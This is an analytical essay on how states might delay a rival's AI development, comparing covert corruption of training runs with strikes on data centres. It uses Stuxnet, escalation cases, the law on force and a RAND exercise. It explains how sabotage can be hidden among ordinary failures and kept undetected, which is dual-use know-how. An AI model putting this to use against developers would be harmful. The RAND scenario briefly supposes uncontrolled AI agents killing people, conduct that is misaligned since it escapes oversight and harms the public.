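A victim that discovers sabotage late may react more angrily than it would have at the start. Suppose an American developer learns in 2028 that China has been corrupting its training runs for two years. The Americans would wonder what else they hadn't found, and they would reconsider any AI agreements the two governments had signed in the meantime. A data centre strike does more obvious damage, but the victim knows when it happened.

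Past cases only partly support this worry. From March 2020, Russian intelligence spread malicious code through software updates from the American company SolarWinds. The public learned of it in December, and the United States responded the following April by imposing sanctions and expelling ten Russian officials. But the Russians seem to have been spying, which governments are used to.

Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, is a closer match for covert degradation of an AI model. Iran didn't respond with open force after it was discovered in 2010. According to a 2013 National Security Agency document published by *The Intercept*, Iran attacked American banks' websites in retaliation for Western action against its nuclear programme. So the discovery of covert sabotage led to retaliation, but mostly of a kind the United States could withstand.

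A victim might also retaliate for sabotage that never happened, because training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons. Suppose a developer has 1,000 unexplained faults in a year, and two of them are sabotage. Suppose also its investigators recognise 90% of sabotage and mistake 1% of ordinary faults for it. They would raise about 12 alarms, and about 10 of them would be false.

These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever sabotage is rare compared with ordinary bugs. Investigators can recheck an alarm before they take it to the government. In a crisis they'd have less time, and the obvious rival would be the first suspect. The rival would deny involvement whether or not it was guilty. If the victim then retaliated secretly, the rival might discover real sabotage in its own systems and conclude that the victim had attacked first.

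A victim is less likely to mistake an accident for an attack when the threat is overt destruction, because a software bug doesn't look like a missile strike. However, an unexplained fire at a data centre during a crisis could lead to the same mistake.

### What Stokes expects

*Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, considers what the United States might do if China were about to get AGI first. Its author, Jacob Stokes, was a security official in the Obama administration. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already here, without forecasting when it will arrive, and works through the consequences.

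Stokes writes that a country that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems through physical infiltration or a cyberattack, and that the cyberattack "might not provoke large-scale retaliation" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*). He considers missiles and bombs the most dangerous option, carrying "the most escalation risk" (quoted in TechRadar, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*).

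The headlines overstate his support for bombing. CNAS recommends holding an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene to stop China. It also recommends preparing to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first, and setting up diplomatic channels with China on AI.

Stokes's ranking agrees with the record. The acknowledged responses to the Sony and SolarWinds attacks were mild, and TechRadar adds that China has sponsored many cyberattacks on American infrastructure. But none of those attacks threatened to decide which country would dominate the century. In Stokes's scenario, the victim believes it is about to achieve AGI, and a six-month delay might lose it the lead. It could respond much more harshly to a bug than the United States did to the wiper used against Sony, so Stokes is right to hedge with "might".

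The Chinese state newspaper Global Times took the report as a threat. Its editorial *Military strikes on China’s data centers* calls talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism", stresses CNAS's closeness to official Washington, and notes that both countries have nuclear weapons. The editorial isn't government policy, but it suggests that Chinese leaders would find it hard to ignore a real strike.

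### Nuclear policy and the law on force

Wildeford and Delaney's argument that an attack on American AI could bring nuclear retaliation relies on the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review. The review is vaguer than their summary. It reserves nuclear weapons for "extreme circumstances", which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", and gives attacks on civilian infrastructure as one example. It lists cyberattacks elsewhere among the threats to the United States, but this passage neither mentions them nor rules them out.

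The review that replaced it in 2022 used similar language about extreme circumstances and said that nuclear weapons also help to deter a narrow range of other attacks with strategic effects. A president could probably apply either version to the destruction of several large data centres, but would find it much harder to apply them to a model that scores two points lower than it should. The policy therefore supports Stokes's ranking, but it is deliberately vague, so an attacker can't be sure where the limit is.

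International law draws a similar distinction. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another and allows self-defence against an armed attack. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a study by an international group of legal experts, treats a cyber operation as a use of force if its scale and effects are comparable to those of a physical use of force. In a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States, the International Court of Justice held that only the gravest uses of force are armed attacks. The American government disagrees and claims a right of self-defence against any illegal use of force.

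Nobody has tested these rules on the sabotage of an AI model. The table gives a plausible reading.

| Attack | Is it a use of force? |
|---|---|
| Poisoned data or altered settings that make a model worse | Probably not, since nothing physical breaks |
| A wiper that erases a cluster's software | Disputed, and more likely if the cluster stays down for a long time |
| Malware that ruins chips or power equipment | Probably, by comparison with Stuxnet |
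| Drones or missiles that hit a data centre | Yes, and very likely an armed attack |

France said in 2019 that a cyberattack might count as a use of force even without physical damage. Covert degradation that set back a military AI project by a year could test that position.

An attack that falls short of force can still be illegal, and the victim may then take countermeasures, which are acts that would normally break the law but are allowed in response to another state's breach. Countermeasures must be proportionate and can't involve force. If the victim blames the wrong state, its countermeasures are themselves illegal. A private company's actions generally count as its government's only if the government directed or controlled them, so an accident like the one at Hugging Face wouldn't make the United States the attacker.

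The law therefore makes it harder to justify a violent response to covert degradation, and requires the victim to identify the attacker correctly. A frightened government may not follow the law, but it will want allies, who are more likely to help if it has a legal case.

### How officials act when they don't know

RAND has tested how people in government might respond to an attack they can't attribute. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises, each with a different group, that began in spring 2025. Participants played senior American officials advising the president. In the scenario, a massive cyberattack had struck vehicles, robots, drones and infrastructure, and 26 people were dead in Los Angeles. In the first half of the exercise, nobody knew who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents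 outside anyone's control had carried out the attack.

The players wanted different responses depending on whom they suspected. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks, but they couldn't ask for that help while preparing to fight China.

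Some measures made sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of military systems and isolating data centres that the attackers might have reached. But the players said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive action. A victim that has found one bug and suspects ten more faces much the same uncertainty, so a covert saboteur who counts on confusion to prevent a response may provoke one instead.

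The players also wanted a way to tell whether an AI agent had attacked by accident or on purpose. Hugging Face faced that question a year later. All four groups thought cooperation with China would be vital against a rogue AI, and that setting up a private channel in advance would help. CNAS reports that in May 2026, American and Chinese leaders told their representatives to set up a channel for talks on AI.

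The exercises are a limited guide to how officials behave. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts, and one group had only one official. The simulated attack was also far more frightening than a spoiled training run. A spoiled run would cause no deaths and leave no burning vehicles, so real officials would have more time to investigate and less pressure to be seen doing something, and they might find it easier to do nothing.

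### Answering strikes during a war

Russia and Ukraine each already know who is attacking them, so attribution did not delay Ukraine's response. Ukraine struck Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on the same kind of target. The following week, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, Ukraine hit another Russian data centre, which Sberbank was still building.

A strike on a data centre can thus lead to a response in kind without causing a nuclear war, even when one side has nuclear weapons. But Russia and Ukraine had already been fighting a full-scale war for more than four years, and Russia is too far behind in AI for the loss of three sites to threaten its chances of leading the field. An American strike on China's best AI cluster would start a war between two nuclear powers by attacking something that China might consider essential to its survival.

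The exchange may still make governments readier to consider such strikes. On 13 October, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and undersea cables in the Gulf would be targets if fighting there resumed, a threat that would have sounded odd a few years earlier. Data centres have now been attacked in two wars in one year, so military planners have reason to list them as targets alongside power stations and bridges. A government that loses a data centre in a future war will also have precedents for attacking the enemy's in return.

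## Which attack causes the longer delay?

Some simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much time each kind of attack costs the victim. For covert degradation,

covert delay = (time undetected × share of that work lost) + time to diagnose and repair.

For overt destruction,

overt delay = (share of usable compute lost × replacement time) + work lost since the last surviving checkpoint.

The share of compute lost is the share the developer still lacks after shifting work to other sites. If it lacks 20% of its compute for five months, it loses one month of work.

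The table works through four cases. The inputs are illustrative and don't come from any real attack.

| Attack | Inputs | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden bug, found late | 3 months undetected, half the work lost, 3 weeks of repair | 2.2 months |
| Hidden bug, found early | 2 weeks undetected, half the work lost, 3 weeks of repair | About 1 month |
| Strike on one site of many | 15% of compute lost for 10 months | 1.5 months |
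| Strikes on most sites | 80% of compute lost for a year | 9.6 months |

The figures for overt destruction are based on the assumptions that progress is proportional to compute and that recent checkpoints survive elsewhere, which would make the last term close to zero.

The hidden bug causes a longer delay than the strike in the first comparison, but different assumptions can easily reverse that result. If engineers find the bug after two weeks, most of the delay is repair time. If the attacker can destroy most of the rival's compute, a bug that spoils half the work would have to stay hidden for almost 18 months to cause as long a delay.

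Half the work is a lot to lose to a bug that goes unnoticed for three months, and a developer would lose that much mostly by discarding work it no longer trusts. If it keeps the work instead, and the bug has wasted only 18% of the training time, which is equivalent to a 1% rise in the final loss, the total delay is only 1.2 months. But a developer that can't tell when the tampering began may also discard good work from before it, and lose more than the three months.

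### What the arithmetic leaves out

Losing some compute probably slows research less than proportionally, because a developer that loses some of its chips will drop its least promising experiments first. If research speed grew with the square root of compute, losing 15% of the chips would slow research by only 8%, and the ten-month shortage would cause a delay of 0.8 months instead of 1.5. Losing 80% for a year would cause a delay of 6.6 months. But if the missing 15% included the only cluster big enough for the next large training run, that run might be delayed by the full ten months.

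The delay also depends on how close the rival is to its goal. A developer with one month of work left could finish it in five months on a fifth of its compute. The attack would then delay it by four months, not 9.6.

Either attack can fail. If the bug in the first example has a 50% chance of working, the expected delay falls from 2.2 months to 1.1. A failed missile attack may still start a war, while the victim may never notice a failed bug.

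An attacker can repeat covert attacks until the victim finds and closes the way in. Suppose it plants three bugs in turn and the victim gets better at searching, finding the first after three months, the second after six weeks and the third after about three weeks. If the victim loses half its work while each bug is active and spends three weeks on repairs after each discovery, the total delay is about 4.7 months. With the third bug, repairs delay the victim almost twice as long as the lost work does.

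The victim will also check its work more carefully afterwards. If the checks take up 5% of its capacity, they delay it by another 0.6 months for every year it keeps them up. It recovers some of this time because the same checks catch ordinary mistakes. A bombed developer similarly keeps losing time if it spreads its chips over more sites and they work less well together.

As AI speeds up research, a month's delay loses more progress. In Dean's forecast, AI doubles the speed of American research in December 2026 and makes it 1,000 times as fast as the original human pace a year later. A month's delay would lose two months of progress at the human pace in December 2026 and 83 years of it in December 2027.

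When research is accelerating quickly, a short delay can look like a large slowdown. Dean forecasts that the Chinese research multiplier will grow twentyfold between August and December 2027, or about 2.1 times a month. At that rate, a project three weeks behind would have a multiplier about 40% lower than if it were on schedule, which matches the slowdown he forecasts for December. A single hidden bug seems far too weak to cause a 40% slowdown when research speed is steady, but it might be enough if progress accelerated that fast.

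Automation could also change which attack causes the longer delay. AI agents might find in hours a bug that would have taken engineers weeks, but they couldn't make a replacement power transformer arrive much sooner. That would shorten the delay from covert degradation more than the delay from overt destruction, unless the attacker's AI became equally good at hiding bugs.

### What Stuxnet did at Natanz

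Stuxnet, the malware used against Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, is the best-documented case of covert sabotage against a state's strategic programme. The plant used thousands of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form used in reactors and bombs. Most accounts attribute the attack to the United States and Israel.

Iran's centrifuges were easy to sabotage without arousing suspicion because they broke so often. About 10% could fail in a normal year, according to officials quoted in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). Iran had connected them in cascades of 164 and built a protection system that isolated a failing machine so that the others could keep running. Ralph Langner, a specialist in industrial control systems who studied the malware and the plant for three years, explains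 in *To kill a centrifuge* that operators saw isolated machines on their screens all the time and had no reason to think them unusual.

The first of Stuxnet's two main versions was apparently active by late 2007, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013). It closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in a cascade while gas continued to flow in, which raised the pressure in the rest. It also recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators saw nothing wrong.

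This version could have destroyed hundreds of centrifuges at once, but the attackers designed it to stop before that happened. Langner thinks they wanted the rotors to wear out early instead, because Iranian engineers would have worked out the cause of a mass failure fairly easily. The design was also fragile, since Iran changed the number of centrifuges per cascade over time and any change could have made the attack useless.

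It is not publicly known whether the first version worked. As many as 20% of the centrifuges crashed while the plant was starting up, far more than Iran expected, and output per machine fell sharply in late 2008 and early 2009. The Institute for Science and International Security considers both the crashes and the fall in output consistent with sabotage, but says poor operation could also explain the crashes.

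In 2009 the attackers switched to a simpler method that changed the speed of the rotors. In one attack, the malware was programmed to speed them up by about a third for 15 minutes. Roughly a month later, it was programmed to slow them almost to a stop and then return them to normal speed, a 50-minute sequence that took them through speeds at which they vibrate dangerously. The two attacks then alternated. Albright and colleagues calculate that the motors may not have had time to reach the extreme speeds, though the rotors could have broken anyway.

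The second version was easier to notice. It suspended the plant's normal control code for up to an hour, and staff in the hall might have heard the machines changing speed if they had taken off their ear protection. The attackers may have accepted this risk because they wanted to destroy more centrifuges than the first version could. Langner suspects new people had taken over the operation and were more interested in finding out what such weapons could do.

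The way the new version spread led to its discovery. Someone had to bring the old version in on an infected computer or USB stick, but the new one could copy itself from machine to machine. It used several previously unknown Windows flaws and stolen digital certificates, which made it conspicuous to security researchers once it had spread beyond Iran. VirusBlokAda, a Belarusian antivirus company, found it in mid-2010, after the sabotage had been going on, perhaps with interruptions, for about two and a half years.

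Iran's government claimed that its experts caught the malware, but Albright and colleagues couldn't determine when Iran learned of the attack. Someone uploaded a sample of the first version to a public scanning service in 2007, but antivirus companies didn't understand what it was until years after they found the second version.

### How much did Stuxnet delay Iran?

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly counted the centrifuges at Natanz, and outsiders used those counts to look for damage.

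Albright and colleagues found signs of a real setback. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of those installed, in late 2009 or early 2010. By the end of January 2010, it had disconnected 11 of the 18 cascades in the plant's worst-affected module, which still hadn't fully recovered in August. Albright and colleagues concluded that if the attackers wanted to break a limited number of machines without being noticed, they "may have succeeded, at least temporarily".

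Two months later the same researchers called the attack's effect "significant", according to Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011). Their institute, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), added that Iran had turned off many more centrifuges than the 1,000 it lost. But Albright and Stricker wrote in *Iran's Nuclear Program in 2011* that Iran had "largely recovered" by the end of that year.

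Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, saw no setback in the IAEA data. She called the evidence of Stuxnet's impact "circumstantial and inconclusive" in the abstract of *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013). The plant's performance had improved every year, including the period when Stuxnet was supposedly breaking its machines. She allowed that growth might have been even faster without the attack, as quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran’s nuclear program?*

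She also argued that Stuxnet may have helped Iran. It made the Iranians more careful about security, which made later cyberattacks harder, and other countries relaxed because they believed the programme had suffered a major setback. The Cato Institute, an American think tank, notes that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013. It quotes the political scientist Jon Lindsay that Stuxnet caused at best "a temporary slow-down in the enrichment rate itself".

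Rising output shows that Stuxnet didn't stop the programme, but the attack may still have delayed it, since Iran might have produced even more otherwise. Albright and colleagues admit that output rose just as the centrifuges were disappearing, but point out that it remained far below what the machines were designed to produce.

Their figures allow a crude estimate of the delay. In mid-2009, Iran was enriching uranium in about 30 cascades. The number fell to 24 by November and stayed at 23 or 24 until August 2010, then rose by about six that November. The total shortfall equals about three months of work at the mid-2009 level. If Iran would otherwise have run every cascade in the damaged module, the loss is closer to five months.

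Stuxnet's effect could be smaller than the estimate, since some cascades may have stopped for ordinary reasons and the remaining ones produced more than before. It could also be larger, since the estimate leaves out any harm from the first version and any new cascades Iran put off starting. The inspectors' figures are therefore compatible with no delay or a delay of several months. Barzashka and Albright disagree mainly about how well Iran would have done without the attack.

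Other estimates were much higher. Langner put the setback at two years, and the security company Kaspersky Lab said it might be five years or more, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Langner has also said the impact is unclear, since outsiders don't know how many of the plant's controllers the malware infected.

Langner, unusually, compares the covert attack directly with an overt one. He thinks that destroying every running centrifuge at once would have set Iran back no more than the two years he estimates for the covert attack. In the summer of 2010, Iran was operating about 4,000 centrifuges and had another 5,000 in stock, so it could have replaced its losses quickly. He adds that an earthquake destroyed 4,000 Pakistani centrifuges in 1981 and Pakistan still built a bomb. But his argument depends on Iran's spares, and few AI developers have enough idle chips to replace a large cluster.

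### How far a centrifuge resembles a training run

Stuxnet was closer to sabotage that makes chips fail early than to a bug that corrupts a model, because the Iranians could see that their machines were breaking but not why.

The attackers' methods would partly carry over to AI. They hid the damage among failures the victim already expected, and a saboteur of a training run could do the same. They needed detailed knowledge of the plant, and they reached the plant even though it wasn't connected to the internet. They also had to choose between doing more damage and staying hidden. They were discovered after they began to favour damage, although it was the way the malware spread that exposed it.

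The delay Stuxnet caused in Iran is harder to apply to AI. The uranium Iran enriched during the attack was still good, so Iran lost only what the broken centrifuges would have produced. An AI developer that finds corruption in a training run may have to discard all the training done since the tampering, so covert sabotage could set back an AI project more than it set back Iran.

Other differences favour the AI developer, which can restore clean code in minutes and replay part of a run. Iran had to manufacture and install new centrifuges, and had no similar way to repeat a month of enrichment. A bug in a frontier training run is therefore unlikely to last as long as Stuxnet did, unless it is somewhere developers seldom look.

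Time also mattered less to Iran. Langner thinks it was pursuing a long-term strategy and wasn't rushing to build a stockpile. In a close AI race, a delay of three to five months could decide who finishes first. Stuxnet is good evidence that a state can keep sabotage hidden for years at a closely guarded site, but weak evidence of how long a similar effort would delay an AI developer.

### Why the covert estimate is less certain

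The next table gives a plausible range for one hidden bug and for one strike on a known data centre. These inputs are also illustrative.

| | Short delay | Middle case | Long delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Hidden bug** | 2 weeks undetected, 5% of the work lost, 1 week of repair: about 1 week | 3 months undetected, half lost, 3 weeks of repair: 2.2 months | 6 months undetected, all lost, 2 months of repair: 8 months |
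| **Strike on one site** | 10% of compute lost for 6 months: 0.6 months | 15% lost for 10 months: 1.5 months | 25% lost for 14 months: 3.5 months |

The longest covert delay is about 30 times the shortest, while the longest overt delay is about six times the shortest. The delay from a strike can depend heavily on the target, which the attacker chooses. The attacker can estimate how much of the rival's compute is at a site from the site's size and power supply, and can find out how long new chips and transformers take to arrive.

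An attacker has no similar way to find out how long a bug will stay hidden, because that depends on which checks the rival runs, how suspicious its engineers are, and luck. How much work the rival loses depends partly on what it decides to throw away after finding the bug.

Past cases don't give a reliable average delay for covert sabotage. The most successful operations may still be secret. Langner thinks the first version of Stuxnet might never have been discovered if the attackers hadn't released the second. Failed operations are missing from the record too, because nobody has a reason to look for a bug that does nothing. The known cases could therefore make covert sabotage seem more or less effective than it is.

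Even when researchers know about an attack, they may not be able to tell how much delay it caused. International inspectors regularly published counts of the centrifuges at Natanz, yet estimates of the effect of the attack there still range from a net benefit for Iran to a delay of five years or more. No inspectors publish figures on the pace of an AI developer's research.

Overt attacks also leave some doubt about the length of the delay. Israel clearly destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, but Iraq continued its nuclear work in secret, so historians can still argue about how long the bombing delayed that work.

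This uncertainty affects which attack causes the longer delay on average. Suppose a strike has a 90% chance of causing a 1.5-month delay and otherwise causes none. Its expected delay is 1.35 months. Suppose also that a hidden bug has a 50% chance of doing nothing, a 40% chance of causing a 2.2-month delay and a 10% chance of causing an eight-month delay. Its expected delay is about 1.7 months, which is longer than the strike's. But if the chance of the eight-month delay is only 2% and the chance of the 2.2-month delay rises to 48%, the bug's expected delay falls to about 1.2 months, which is shorter than the strike's.

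Nobody has the evidence to say whether the figure is 2% or 10%. Someone might reasonably choose 10% because Stuxnet stayed hidden for so long, or 2% because developers monitor their training runs so closely. People who agree about every known case could therefore still disagree about which attack causes the longer delay.

The choice of attack may also depend on the attacker's goal. A state that needs to delay its rival by at least a month, perhaps to finish negotiating a treaty, would prefer the strike in this example because it has a 90% chance of doing so, compared with 50% for the bug. A state that can keep trying for years might prefer the bug, because one very long delay could make up for several failures.

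*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) refers to the "relative ease" of sabotaging a destabilising AI project. Doing some damage may be relatively easy, but the threat of sabotage deters a rival only if the rival expects a delay long enough to make its project pointless. A government that believed the lower estimates of Stuxnet's effect might decide to continue despite the risk of a hidden bug.
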